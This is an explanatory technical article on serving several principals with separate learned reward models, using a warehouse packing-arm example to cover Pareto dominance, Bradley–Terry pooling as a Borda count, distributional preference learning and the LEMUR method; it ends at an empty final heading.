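# Aligning one agent to several principals with separate learned reward models

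## What is the problem of serving several principals?

An AI agent, such as a robot or a chatbot, often has to act for several people or groups, called its principals, who want different things from it. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, has mostly dealt with the simpler case of one human and one AI system, as *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) observed. One approach to serving several principals is to learn a separate reward model for each, a function that scores the agent's behaviour as that principal would. This approach then trains the agent to trade those scores off in various ways, and leaves somebody to choose openly among the trade-offs.

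A robot arm that packs boxes in a warehouse may have to serve two principals. The shift manager, principal A, wants the boxes packed fast. The maintenance engineer, principal B, wants the joints and grippers to last, which calls for slower and gentler motion. Neither is mistaken, but no way of running the arm gives both everything they want. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar conflict in wind turbines, where producing more power also means faster wear. Turning some turbines slightly out of the wind keeps their wake off the turbines behind and can raise the output of the whole farm, but it also puts more load on their parts.

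### Policies, returns and learned rewards

A policy is a rule that gives, for every state the agent may meet, a probability for each action it could take. In reinforcement learning the agent improves its policy by trial and error. Each step earns a reward, which is a number, and the return is the total over an episode, usually with later steps counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

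Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Because chance affects both the actions and their results, the return of a policy usually means the average return over many episodes.

Somebody has to supply the agent's reward. It is easy to write a formula for boxes packed per minute, but hard to write one for motion that a maintenance engineer would call gentle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that simple human judgements can replace the formula even in fairly complex tasks. In each pairwise comparison, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to respond, and a whole task took between half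 an hour and five hours of human time.

To get from comparisons to scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of the reward model's scores over the steps of clip $\sigma$. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}$$

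so that the log-odds of preferring clip 1 equal $\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)$. Clips with equal scores split the answers evenly. A lead of one point predicts that the person picks the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time, and a lead of three points predicts 95%. Chess players will recognise the Elo system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. Only the gap counts: adding ten points to both clips changes no prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded answers, and the agent then learns from the model's scores as it would from a handwritten reward.

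Christiano and colleagues fitted one reward function per task. That was reasonable because their contractors judged the clips against a one- or two-sentence written description of the task. The manager and the engineer share no such description. They would give different answers to the same question about the same two clips, and each would be right about what he or she wants.

### Comparing policies that have two returns

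With several principals the reward becomes a vector, a list with one entry for each of them, and so does the return. Suppose that training has produced five policies for the packing arm, with these returns:

| Policy | Return to A (speed) | Return to B (low wear) | Better for both principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 13 | 2 | none |
| Q | 9 | 5 | none |
| R | 6 | 6 | none |
| S | 2 | 9 | none |
| T | 5 | 4 | Q and R |

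If only the manager mattered, the five would stand in a plain order from P down to S. With two columns the order is partial, as Hayes and colleagues put it: some pairs of policies have a clear winner and others do not. The test is Pareto dominance. Write $V_i^{\pi}$ for the return of policy $\pi$ to principal $i$. Policy $\pi$ dominates policy $\pi'$ when

$$V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for at least one } i.$$

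Q dominates T because it gives A 9 points instead of 5 and B 5 points instead of 4. R also dominates T, since it gives each of them 6 points, so nobody has a reason to run T while Q and R are available. P does not dominate T because B would lose two points if P replaced T, and S does not because A would lose three.

The other four are Pareto-optimal, which means that no available policy is better for one principal and at least as good for the other. Their return vectors form the Pareto front. Moving from P to Q lowers A's return by four and raises B's by three. Moving from Q to R lowers A's by three and raises B's by one, and moving from R to S lowers A's by four and raises B's by three. The front depends on which policies are available. A sixth policy with returns of (10, 6), for example, would dominate both Q and R and remove them from the front.

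Dominance never sets A's points against B's. It compares A with A and B with B, which makes it hard to object to, and also makes it weak: it eliminates T and leaves four candidates. To get down to one, the commonest device is the weighted sum. Each principal receives a policy weight, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the agent maximises

$$w_A V_A + w_B V_B.$$

Turning a vector into a single number, in this way or any other, is called scalarisation. With equal weights, the five policies score 7.5, 7, 6, 5.5 and 4.5, in the order of the table, so P wins. With weights of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, Q wins with 6.6 against 6.4 for P. With 0.2 and 0.8, S wins easily. The policies that are best for some choice of weights form the convex coverage set, which here is P, Q and S. R is Pareto-optimal, but it is not best for any choice of weights.

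If an engineer chose equal weights because they looked neutral and trained a single policy on them, the result would be P. The maintenance engineer would get 2 points out of a possible 9, and neither principal would learn that a slightly different weighting leads to Q. Hayes and colleagues object to fixing the weights in advance for similar reasons. Behaviour can change far out of proportion to the weights, so whoever sets them is guessing, and the guess decides a question that the people the system serves should decide. Hayes and colleagues also cite an early study of a wet clutch, which had to engage fast and smoothly. The study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results, but a later study tried several ways of combining them and found better policies.

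### Where to start: agreement, formulas or feedback

The table lists the returns as if they were already known. In practice, someone has to find out what A and B want before filling them in, and the methods differ most in how they find this out.

One way is to seek consensus first. The manager and the engineer agree on how the arm should behave, and the developers train it on the agreement as though it had one principal. For language models, *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes curated consensus datasets and aggregation rules that designers write by hand in this category. Its examples include a 2022 project by Michiel Bakker and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences, and a 2024 paper by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues on AI that helps people find common ground in democratic deliberation. Seeking consensus is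 attractive because people who talk can give reasons and change their minds. But consensus takes a lot of effort to obtain, and *LEMUR* adds that it is brittle when preferences shift after deployment. Principals who bargain before any training also do not know what the arm can do. The manager and the engineer could settle on a speed limit that produces T, and both be content with it, because nobody has shown them Q.

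Another approach assumes that each principal's utility is already known. This is the usual assumption in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on vector rewards. A designer writes one reward function for each entry of the vector, and the algorithm searches for good trade-offs. The designer does not need to know how much each objective should count. For example, Hayes and colleagues discuss a reservoir whose stakeholders disagree about floods, irrigation and hydropower, and they recommend computing a set of good policies now and letting a local council or government choose among them later. But each objective still needs a formula, so the method cannot be applied to a principal who can recognise gentle motion but cannot define it.

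The remaining option is to learn each principal's utility separately, from that principal's own feedback, and to trade the learned utilities off afterwards. This approach developed over roughly a decade. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) did something similar outside reinforcement learning. It used 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, collected by the Moral Machine, a website that presents visitors with dilemmas about self-driving cars. The method learns a preference model for every voter, condenses these into one summary model, and applies a voting rule to the preferences that the summary implies for the dilemma at hand. It outputs a single choice between given outcomes, so it trains no policy, and it merges the individual models before the vote.

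*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) brought separate rewards into reinforcement learning. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, to learn one reward function from each expert's demonstrations. Pairwise comparisons then determine how much weight each function gets, and the agent learns a single policy tuned to those answers. Peschl and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds with simulated experts. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) removed the need for handwritten rewards by learning a vector of rewards from comparisons alone, though Adikari and colleagues point out that the method assumes a single teacher, meaning one principal who gives all the feedback. *LEMUR* (July 2026) combines these approaches. It learns a reward model for each teacher from comparisons while the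 agent trains, and it produces a set of policies.

Researchers who study voting and collective choice have arrived at a similar structure. In the formal model of *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), each group of stakeholders states its preferences separately, either as labelled comparisons or in ordinary language. A social choice function, in effect a voting rule, then selects one outcome. The scheme does not require a reward model for each group, but it can use them because their scores imply a ranking.

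Separate learning keeps the disagreement visible until there are concrete policies to disagree about. But every principal has to give enough feedback to train a usable model, and the entries in the table become estimates, so a policy that looks like Q on the learned scores might actually be T. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) raises a deeper objection by disputing three assumptions behind systems that collect and combine individual preferences: that people have fixed preferences over the options on offer, that those preferences capture everything they value, and that some way of combining them is best for the group. The maintenance engineer may prefer one clip to the other and still think that the arm needs a different gripper, which no number of clip comparisons would reveal. This seems to me a fair objection to any method that learns only from comparisons, and it is the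 best argument for keeping some of the discussion that consensus-first methods require.

### Attributes and people

In much of the literature on multiple objectives, the objectives are attributes of behaviour, such as helpfulness, safety or energy use, rather than the preferences of particular principals. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between giving each value its own entry in the reward vector and giving each stakeholder one. For the first design, their language model examples include systems whose objectives are all attributes. One has separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, another balances harmfulness, helpfulness and humour, and a third has 19 objectives, including honesty and verbosity.

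Serving several principals is easy to confuse with balancing several attributes, because the mathematics of dominance and weighted sums is the same for both. But a system with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety may still have pooled everyone's feedback inside each model. If half the annotators find blunt answers helpful and the other half do not, the helpfulness score hides their disagreement, however carefully the designers balance it against safety. Giving little weight to humour makes a chatbot duller, whereas giving little weight to a principal leaves a person poorly served. Principals, unlike attributes, can also answer strategically.

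In most real cases both layers are present, since each principal cares about several attributes and the principals weight them differently. Adikari and colleagues build their experiments this way. One of their simulated robots, a running two-legged figure called MO-Cheetah, has two attributes, forward speed, which is rewarded, and effort, which is penalized. The teachers in the main tests are scripted, meaning a program answers the comparisons using a known formula, and each teacher has fixed weights over the attributes. Teacher A puts 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on effort, and teacher B does the reverse. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a fast stretch of running might score 10 for speed and −5 for effort, and a slow one 6 and −1. Teacher A then values the fast stretch at 4 and the slow one at 3.2, while teacher B values them at 1 and 1.8. Teacher A therefore prefers the fast stretch and teacher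 B the slow one, even though both like speed and dislike effort.

A profile describes what one teacher wants, whereas the policy weights determine how much each teacher counts. The number of attributes can also differ from the number of teachers. Adikari and colleagues give an example with three attributes and two teachers, in which the agent learns a reward vector with two entries. Their motivating case is less clear-cut than their experiments. In it, a robot's ordinary operators can judge whether it grasped an object, but experts have to judge long-term wear. The operators and experts may well want the same things and differ only in what they are competent to judge, in which case the separate reward models represent attributes rather than teachers.

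Vamplew and colleagues sketched an agent with both layers, in which the rewards represent values, each stakeholder has a personal utility function over them, and a further function combines the stakeholders' utilities. In 2024 they knew of no work that had built one. They also warned that most algorithms in the field are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most studies use between two and four. That limit leaves room for a short list of attributes, but usually not for a list of everyone a system affects.

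## Why not train one reward model on everyone's feedback?

The obvious way around that limit is to train a single reward model on everyone's comparisons, however many people there are. Language model developers usually collect comparisons from many annotators, drop the names and fit one Bradley–Terry model to the pool. The model gives each option one score even when annotators want opposite things, so fitting it combines their preferences by some rule, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

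### What the pooled scores leave out

Suppose that ten people at the warehouse compare two clips, x and y. Six prefer x and four prefer y. The Bradley–Terry model fits best when its predicted probability equals the observed share, which gives

$$\hat R(x) - \hat R(y) = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

The four who prefer y may care only slightly, or they may expect x to wreck the grippers, but the gap is 0.41 either way. It would also be 0.41 if all ten were close to indifferent and each picked x six times out of ten. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores, so a bitterly contested choice looks the same as a close one.

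The share of labels favouring x can partly reflect how strongly people feel, because under the Bradley–Terry model people with more at stake answer more consistently. If x is better by 0.2 points for the six and worse by 3 points for the four, the six pick x 55% of the time and the four only 5% of the time. Then 35% of the labels favour x, and the pooled model ranks y first. But the effect soon levels off. Raising the stake of the four from 3 points to 30 lowers the share by only two more percentage points, since they were already choosing y almost every time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when answers are perfectly consistent, a strong preference looks the same as one just large enough to break a tie.

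A better training algorithm could not recover the information that anonymous labels leave out. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this with an example in which two kinds of people are equally common and everyone chooses the option they like better. In one case, option b is worth 3 points more than option a to the first kind and 1 point less to the second, so b is better on average. In the other case, b is worth 1 point more to the first kind and 3 points less to the second, so b is worse on average. The labels split evenly in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on anonymous labels must rank the options the same way in both, and in one of them that ranking is wrong. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to people whose choices are partly random.

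### The Borda count

What the pooled model does learn is a ranking by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also show. The Borda count is an old voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. For comparisons it becomes an average win rate,

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that prefer $a$ to $b$, and $p(a,a)$ counts as one half. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to give each option any score at all. Its proof rests on a property of the best fit. Leaving aside a small correction that keeps the scores finite, every option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

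$$\sum_{b \ne a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(a)-\hat R(b))}} = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b).$$

An option with more wins must have a higher score for its equation to balance, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

That order can differ from the order of total utility. The table adapts an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues to the ten people at the warehouse, who now compare three clips and always choose the one they like better.

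| Clip | Utility to each of six people | Utility to each of three people | Utility to one person | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 28 | 13 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 5 |

Clip x has more than twice the total utility of y, and it beats both y and z by six votes to four. The pooled model still ranks y first. With the score of z set to zero, solving the equations gives about 1.17 for y and 1.03 for x. These scores predict that 54% of the labels favor y over x, but the true figure is 40%. The error arises because no single set of scores can reproduce all three win rates.

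The majority loses in this example, although people often worry that pooling lets a majority override a minority. It loses because nine people prefer y to z and only six prefer x to z, so y gets extra points from being compared with a clip that hardly anyone wants. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda rule, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.

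The ranking therefore depends on which clips the annotators see. If z made up less than a quarter of the clips shown instead of a third, x would come first, though nobody's preferences had changed. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two types of user in which raising one option's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This dependence remains even with infinitely many labels. They found the same sensitivity when they estimated rewards for three political groups from a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people about buying an electric car. The Borda ranking put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, and a modest change in the sampling gave a different winner.

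The Borda rule also ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another, since it only counts how many options each person ranks below a given one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which helps the majority a little and harms the low-income students a lot. The researchers add that ignoring strength of preference also has a benefit, because an agent that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

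Whether the Borda result is a bad one depends on the goal. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one type of reader strongly favours long summaries, another short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium ones. Pooling the feedback selects medium summaries, which they call promoting mediocrity because long or short ones have the higher average reward. But medium summaries give everybody something, while long ones give two of the three types nothing, and plenty of people would deliberately choose medium. A better objection to pooling is that the choice results from a statistical procedure whose rule changes with the sampling, and that the finished model contains no record of the alternatives.

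### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that works on the same anonymous labels. Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one, to show how its utility varies with whoever is judging. In the simpler version the scores of option $a$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, and the model predicts

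$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread does not measure a shortage of data. It remains however many labels come in, because it stands for differences between the judgements themselves. A summary figure, $r^2$, gives the proportion of all the variation in scores that the options explain. The rest comes from something the model cannot see, such as who answered.

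The method was tested on chatbot comparisons in which half the labels said which response was more helpful and half said which was less harmful, without telling the model which was which. For the version that predicts a normal distribution of scores, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 on the mixture, a drop that revealed the conflict between them. On 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary pooled model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. A second version of the distributional model, which spreads probability over ten fixed scores, reduced this to 13% when responses were ranked by the bottom percentile of their scores, with almost no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

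Ranking by the bottom percentile settles the disagreement by penalising whatever is contested. That suits a chatbot deciding whether to help with a crime. For the packing arm, it would penalise both fast and slow motion, because each displeases one of the principals, and favour something that neither minds much. Somebody still has to decide whether that is the right rule, and the distribution provides little information for that decision. It shows that people disagree about fast motion and about slow motion, but not that those who like one dislike the other. The formula even treats the two scores as independent, as though a different person judged each clip.

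The learned spread also has no fixed scale. Fang and colleagues show that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted answers unchanged. The $r^2$ is also unchanged because it is a ratio, but the size of any one spread means nothing by itself. To fix the scale, they add two coarse labels for each response, one for whether it clears a low bar of quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. These give two equations for the two unknowns, the response's mean and standard deviation. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the annotators did not supply the scale.

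*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a related method that learns several complete reward functions from anonymous labels. For any two responses, the fraction of functions that score the first higher has to match the fraction of annotators who preferred it. Each function represents a coherent set of preferences, so it can show that a taste for speed goes with a dislike of slowness. But no function belongs to the manager or the engineer, so neither could ask for their own function to count more.

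### When pooling is good enough

One advantage of pooling is that the reward model has more labels to train on. If ten principals provide 1,000 comparisons in total, a pooled model trains on all 1,000, while each separate model trains on about 100. Shirali and colleagues criticize pooling but acknowledge that individual reward models take significant resources to train and store. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise in which all the parties share a small set of learned features and each has its own weights on them. The features are learned from everyone's labels, so each party's own labels only have to determine its weights. This works if the parties' preferences depend on the same few features.

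Pooling also works without a record of who gave which label. Many datasets lack this record, and some organisations have good privacy reasons not to keep one. When a thousand strangers give one comparison each, there is too little data to train a separate model for each person, so the realistic choice is between pooling everyone's labels and sorting people into groups.

Pooling does little harm when people agree. If everybody has the same favourite, it gets the most Borda points however they rank the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent across options and equally spread for each. Ordinary inattention meets these conditions. The table above does not, because the ten people differ by 10 points on x and agree on z.

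How much pooling can lose in harder cases is a matter of some dispute. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case. They let utilities run from 0 to 1 and use a parameter $\beta$ for how closely answers follow them. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

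$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and about 2.5 at $\beta=5$. For large $\beta$, the worst case for the Borda rule is at least about twice this floor. When training must also keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does for language models, they found that the loss from pooling can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, have since traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model tends to give. Without the mismatch, pooling comes within a constant factor of the best possible result.

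That is a reasonable defence of pooling for a developer who wants a high average over millions of users. It is less reassuring to a particular principal, because the average can be high while one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) examined the worst-served group, using people's ratings of four coffees and only one simulated comparison from each person. A pooled method that gave everyone the same mix of coffees had a distortion of 1.28 for that group, compared with 1.08 for a method that used information about the groups. Some of the gain came from serving different coffees to different groups, but a packing arm with one conveyor belt cannot give each group a different result.

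Adding annotators can also make the feedback too varied for one reward model. *PrefMoE* (2026) raised the number of annotators from 10 to 100 on a set of simulated movement tasks while keeping the total number of labels fixed. Agents trained with several single-model methods got worse as annotators were added, while those trained on a model that routes different patterns of preference to different sub-networks hardly changed.

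The case for separate models is strong for the packing arm, because its two principals are known by name, can each answer hundreds of questions, and disagree about exactly the clips that matter. When contractors all follow the same written description of a task, as in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, most disagreement is noise, and splitting the labels between separate models would waste them. In less clear cases, a developer can show every principal the same hundred pairs and then repeat some of them. If two principals disagree with each other only slightly more often than they disagree with their own earlier answers, pooling their labels is sensible, unless one of them has a great deal to lose on a few questions. Ignoring even rare disagreements can then do that principal serious harm.

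### Pooling labels and averaging rewards

A single reward can come from fitting one model to everyone's pooled labels, or from fitting a separate model to each principal's labels and averaging the models' scores. People often confuse these two procedures. There is good reason to distinguish them, and Adikari and colleagues include both among the baselines for LEMUR.

Pooling labels gives more weight to the principal who answers more questions. If the manager gives 300 answers and the engineer 100, and they always disagree, 75% of the labels favour the manager. With separate models, having only 100 answers makes the engineer's model less accurate, but it still gets half the weight in the average. The averaged reward can also rank options differently from the pooled one. In the table of clips, averaging the ten people's true utilities selects x, whereas pooling selects y. Averaging learned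 scores would select x only if the scores were on a common scale, which takes further work to establish.

Zhong and colleagues show the difference between pooled and separate reward models with two equally large parties and three options. The first party values A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the second values them at 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so the fitted model gives all three options the same reward, and a random tie-break may select A or C, leaving one party with 0. Averaging the separate rewards also gives a three-way tie, at ½ each, but other ways of combining them don't. Multiplying the two parties' rewards gives 0, ¼ and 0, and taking the lower of the two gives 0, ½ and 0, so both rules select B.

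Averaging the separate rewards therefore means setting the policy weights equal. For the packing arm, equal weights lead to policy P, which serves the engineer badly. If the engineer objects, the developers can change the weights and train again without asking anyone new questions. With a pooled model, they would have to go back to the labels, and if they had discarded the names of the people who gave them, they would have to collect new labels.

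## How is a reward model learned for each principal?

If developers know which principal gave each label, they can fit the Bradley–Terry model separately to each principal's labels. LEMUR, the method of Adikari and colleagues, does this with neural networks while the agent trains. The harder questions are which clips to show the principals and how much a network can learn from labels that record only which of two clips was preferred.

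### Exploration before any feedback

An untrained robot repeats much the same few movements, and a teacher who compares two clips of them has little to go on. LEMUR therefore begins with a phase in which nobody gives feedback and the robot earns a reward for novelty:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among the states already stored, so a posture unlike the earlier ones scores highly. For MO-Cheetah, the running robot, this phase lasts 100,000 steps. When Adikari and colleagues skipped this phase, the robot improved faster at first but ended with lower returns.

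Sessions of questions then alternate with policy training. By default, each teacher on MO-Cheetah answers 300 questions per session and 3,900 in total. A person would need about 3 to 5.5 hours to answer them all at three to five seconds each, the pace of the contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues. Each question shows two 50-step clips drawn at random. Choosing pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain worked only slightly better than drawing them at random. Clip length mattered more. With 300 questions per teacher in total, agents trained on single steps or 35-step clips learned faster early on but levelled off by about 200,000 training steps, while agents trained on 50-step clips kept improving.

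All the clips, even those in the last session, come from the exploration phase, so the teachers never judge what the trained policies do. Adikari and colleagues criticise methods that learn a reward from a fixed set of data because the policy later moves into situations the data do not cover. That criticism partly applies to their own method, since the reward models receive new labels throughout training but only for behaviour from the exploration phase. If a policy in MO-Cheetah develops a gait that exploration never produced, the reward models have to extrapolate. Drawing some of the later clips from the current policies would be a simple change.

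### One network for each teacher

LEMUR gives every teacher a separate network with three hidden layers of 256 units. In the simplest version, the network takes a state and an action and returns a score for that step. The score of a clip is the sum over its 50 steps, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two clips into a predicted probability $P$. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the teacher's labels:

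$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) \,\big]$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the teacher prefers clip 1, 0 if the teacher prefers clip 0, and ½ for a tie.

If the network scores clip 1 one point higher than clip 0, it gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being chosen. If the teacher chooses clip 1, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the teacher chooses clip 0, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores the other way nearly three times as hard, because the push is proportional to the difference between the prediction and the teacher's answer. If the teacher judges the clips equal, training pulls the two scores together.

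Each label compares two whole clips, so the network has to learn from many pairs which of the fifty steps made a clip better. If clips with a hard landing keep losing these comparisons, the score for hard landings falls.

The networks share no parameters, and each one trains only on its own teacher's answers. The shift manager's answers therefore don't affect the scores from the maintenance engineer's network. The drawback is that the engineer's network can't benefit from anything the manager's network learns about the arm's motion.

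### Why each network outputs a vector

In the main version of LEMUR the network returns several numbers for each step, one for each attribute of the task. For MO-Cheetah there are two, speed and effort. LEMUR multiplies them by a list of weights $\omega$ and adds the results to get a score. If $\hat{\mathbf R}_j$ stands for the outputs of teacher $j$'s network, the predicted probability becomes

$$P_j(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0 \mid \omega) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \omega^\top \hat{\mathbf R}_j(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\sum_{i \in \{0,1\}} \exp \sum_t \omega^\top \hat{\mathbf R}_j(s^i_t, a^i_t)}.$$

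If the teacher always answers under the same weights, the labels are not enough to separate the network's outputs for speed and effort. The fast stretch of running from earlier scores 10 for speed and −5 for effort, and the slow one scores 6 and −1, so the fast stretch leads by 4 points on speed and trails by 4 on effort. Under teacher A's weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for effort, its overall lead is 0.8. A network that rated both stretches equally fast, and the fast one 2 points better on effort, would also give it a lead of 0.8. That network would be wrong about both attributes, and no label given under those weights would correct it.

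LEMUR therefore varies the weights from question to question. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1:

$$\omega^{(n)} \sim \text{Dir}(\kappa\, \omega_j)$$

The average draw equals the teacher's profile $\omega_j$, and a larger $\kappa$ keeps the draws closer to it. Adikari and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 30, which gives teacher A's weight on speed a standard deviation of about 0.09, so roughly two thirds of the draws fall between 0.51 and 0.69. The scripted teacher answers each question using the weights drawn for that question. In about 13% of the draws, speed gets less than half the weight, and teacher A then prefers the slow stretch. These answers reveal the mistaken network's error, because it would predict the fast stretch every time.

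Adikari and colleagues acknowledge that this determines the outputs only near the teacher's profile. Weights such as 0.1 and 0.9 almost never come up for teacher A, so the network may badly misjudge what somebody with those weights would prefer. This does not harm policy training, which uses only the outputs weighted by the teacher's own profile, giving one number per teacher. In principle, a network that learned this number directly would work just as well. Adikari and colleagues suspect that the extra constraints protect the network against overfitting, but they do not claim to have shown this.

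### What the learner already knows

To learn from a label, the learner needs the weights under which it was given, and to compute a teacher's score, it needs the teacher's profile. The main version of LEMUR receives both, so the teachers' utilities are only partly unknown. It starts with the weight each teacher puts on speed relative to effort, and has to learn from the labels how each step rates on the two.

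Adikari and colleagues reply that earlier work on preferences with several objectives also supplies the weights. They add that assuming known weights is weaker than the assumption behind every experiment with scripted teachers, that the teacher's utility is a known function of the true reward. Here they conflate what the experimenter knows with what the learner knows. The experimenter must know the function to write the script, but can still withhold it from the learner.

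The assumption is hard to satisfy with human principals. Few people could say which of two clips is better if wear counts for 63% and speed for 37%, and then judge them again at 58% and 42%. A profile also depends on units, since a weight of 0.6 on speed means something different in boxes per minute than in boxes per hour. The engineer therefore cannot state a profile for attributes whose scales the network has yet to learn. Adikari and colleagues suggest that $\kappa$ can express how far to trust a profile that a stakeholder gives only approximately, which helps when the profile is rough but does not solve the problem of undefined units.

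LEMUR also works without this information. In a test on MO-Cheetah, Adikari and colleagues replaced each teacher's network with three plain networks that don't use the profiles. Each outputs a single score and trains with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They kept the exploration, clip length, number of questions and policy training the same. Over five runs, the agent still learned a compromise policy that improved steadily for both teachers, though its returns were lower and varied more between runs than in the main version. If the scripted teachers kept answering under shifting weights, the shifts would have acted as noise in the plain networks' training data, which could account for part of the difference.

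This experiment is a better guide to how LEMUR might perform with real principals than the main comparisons, which supply the weights. It suggests that most of the improvement comes from keeping the teachers' answers separate, and that knowing the weights adds a smaller improvement. But it covers only one simulated robot with two attributes, and all the answers came from programs.

### One model for every set of weights

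LEMUR takes its vector outputs from Pb-MORL, the method of Mu and colleagues, which trains a single network. Each training example consists of two clips, a list of weights, and the teacher's answer under those weights. The network predicts the answer with the formula above, except that later steps count for less. In Pb-MORL the weights range over all possible values, whereas LEMUR keeps them close to a profile.

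Mu and colleagues assume an unusually capable and consistent teacher, who can compare any two clips under any weights. The teacher's answers never depend on when a clip was recorded and never form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under these assumptions and a few technical conditions, they prove that comparing all available policies under every set of weights finds the whole Pareto front if the front is convex. If it is not, comparing the policies on one attribute at a time is enough to find it. In the packing example, no set of weights would select policy R, but asking separately which policy is faster and which is gentler would still show that no other policy dominates it.

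It is reasonable to ask a person separate questions about speed and gentleness. But Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object to asking questions that apply arbitrary numerical weights to such objectives. To answer them, people have to put numbers on their utilities before combining them, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

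To use Pb-MORL with several principals, Adikari and colleagues pooled their teachers' labels, and they attribute its lower returns to the network having to average conflicting answers. That explanation is open to question, because their scripted teachers all judge the same hidden attributes and differ only in the weights. When the weights accompany every label, the labels do not conflict, because a network that rates speed and effort correctly can predict each teacher's answers from that teacher's weights.

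A real conflict would arise if the weights were missing or if the teachers disagreed about the attributes themselves. For example, two engineers might both care mostly about wear but disagree about which motions cause it. No single set of ratings could fit both, so they would need separate networks. This seems to be the strongest reason for using separate networks, but LEMUR's scripted experiments do not include such a case.

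### Learning from demonstrations

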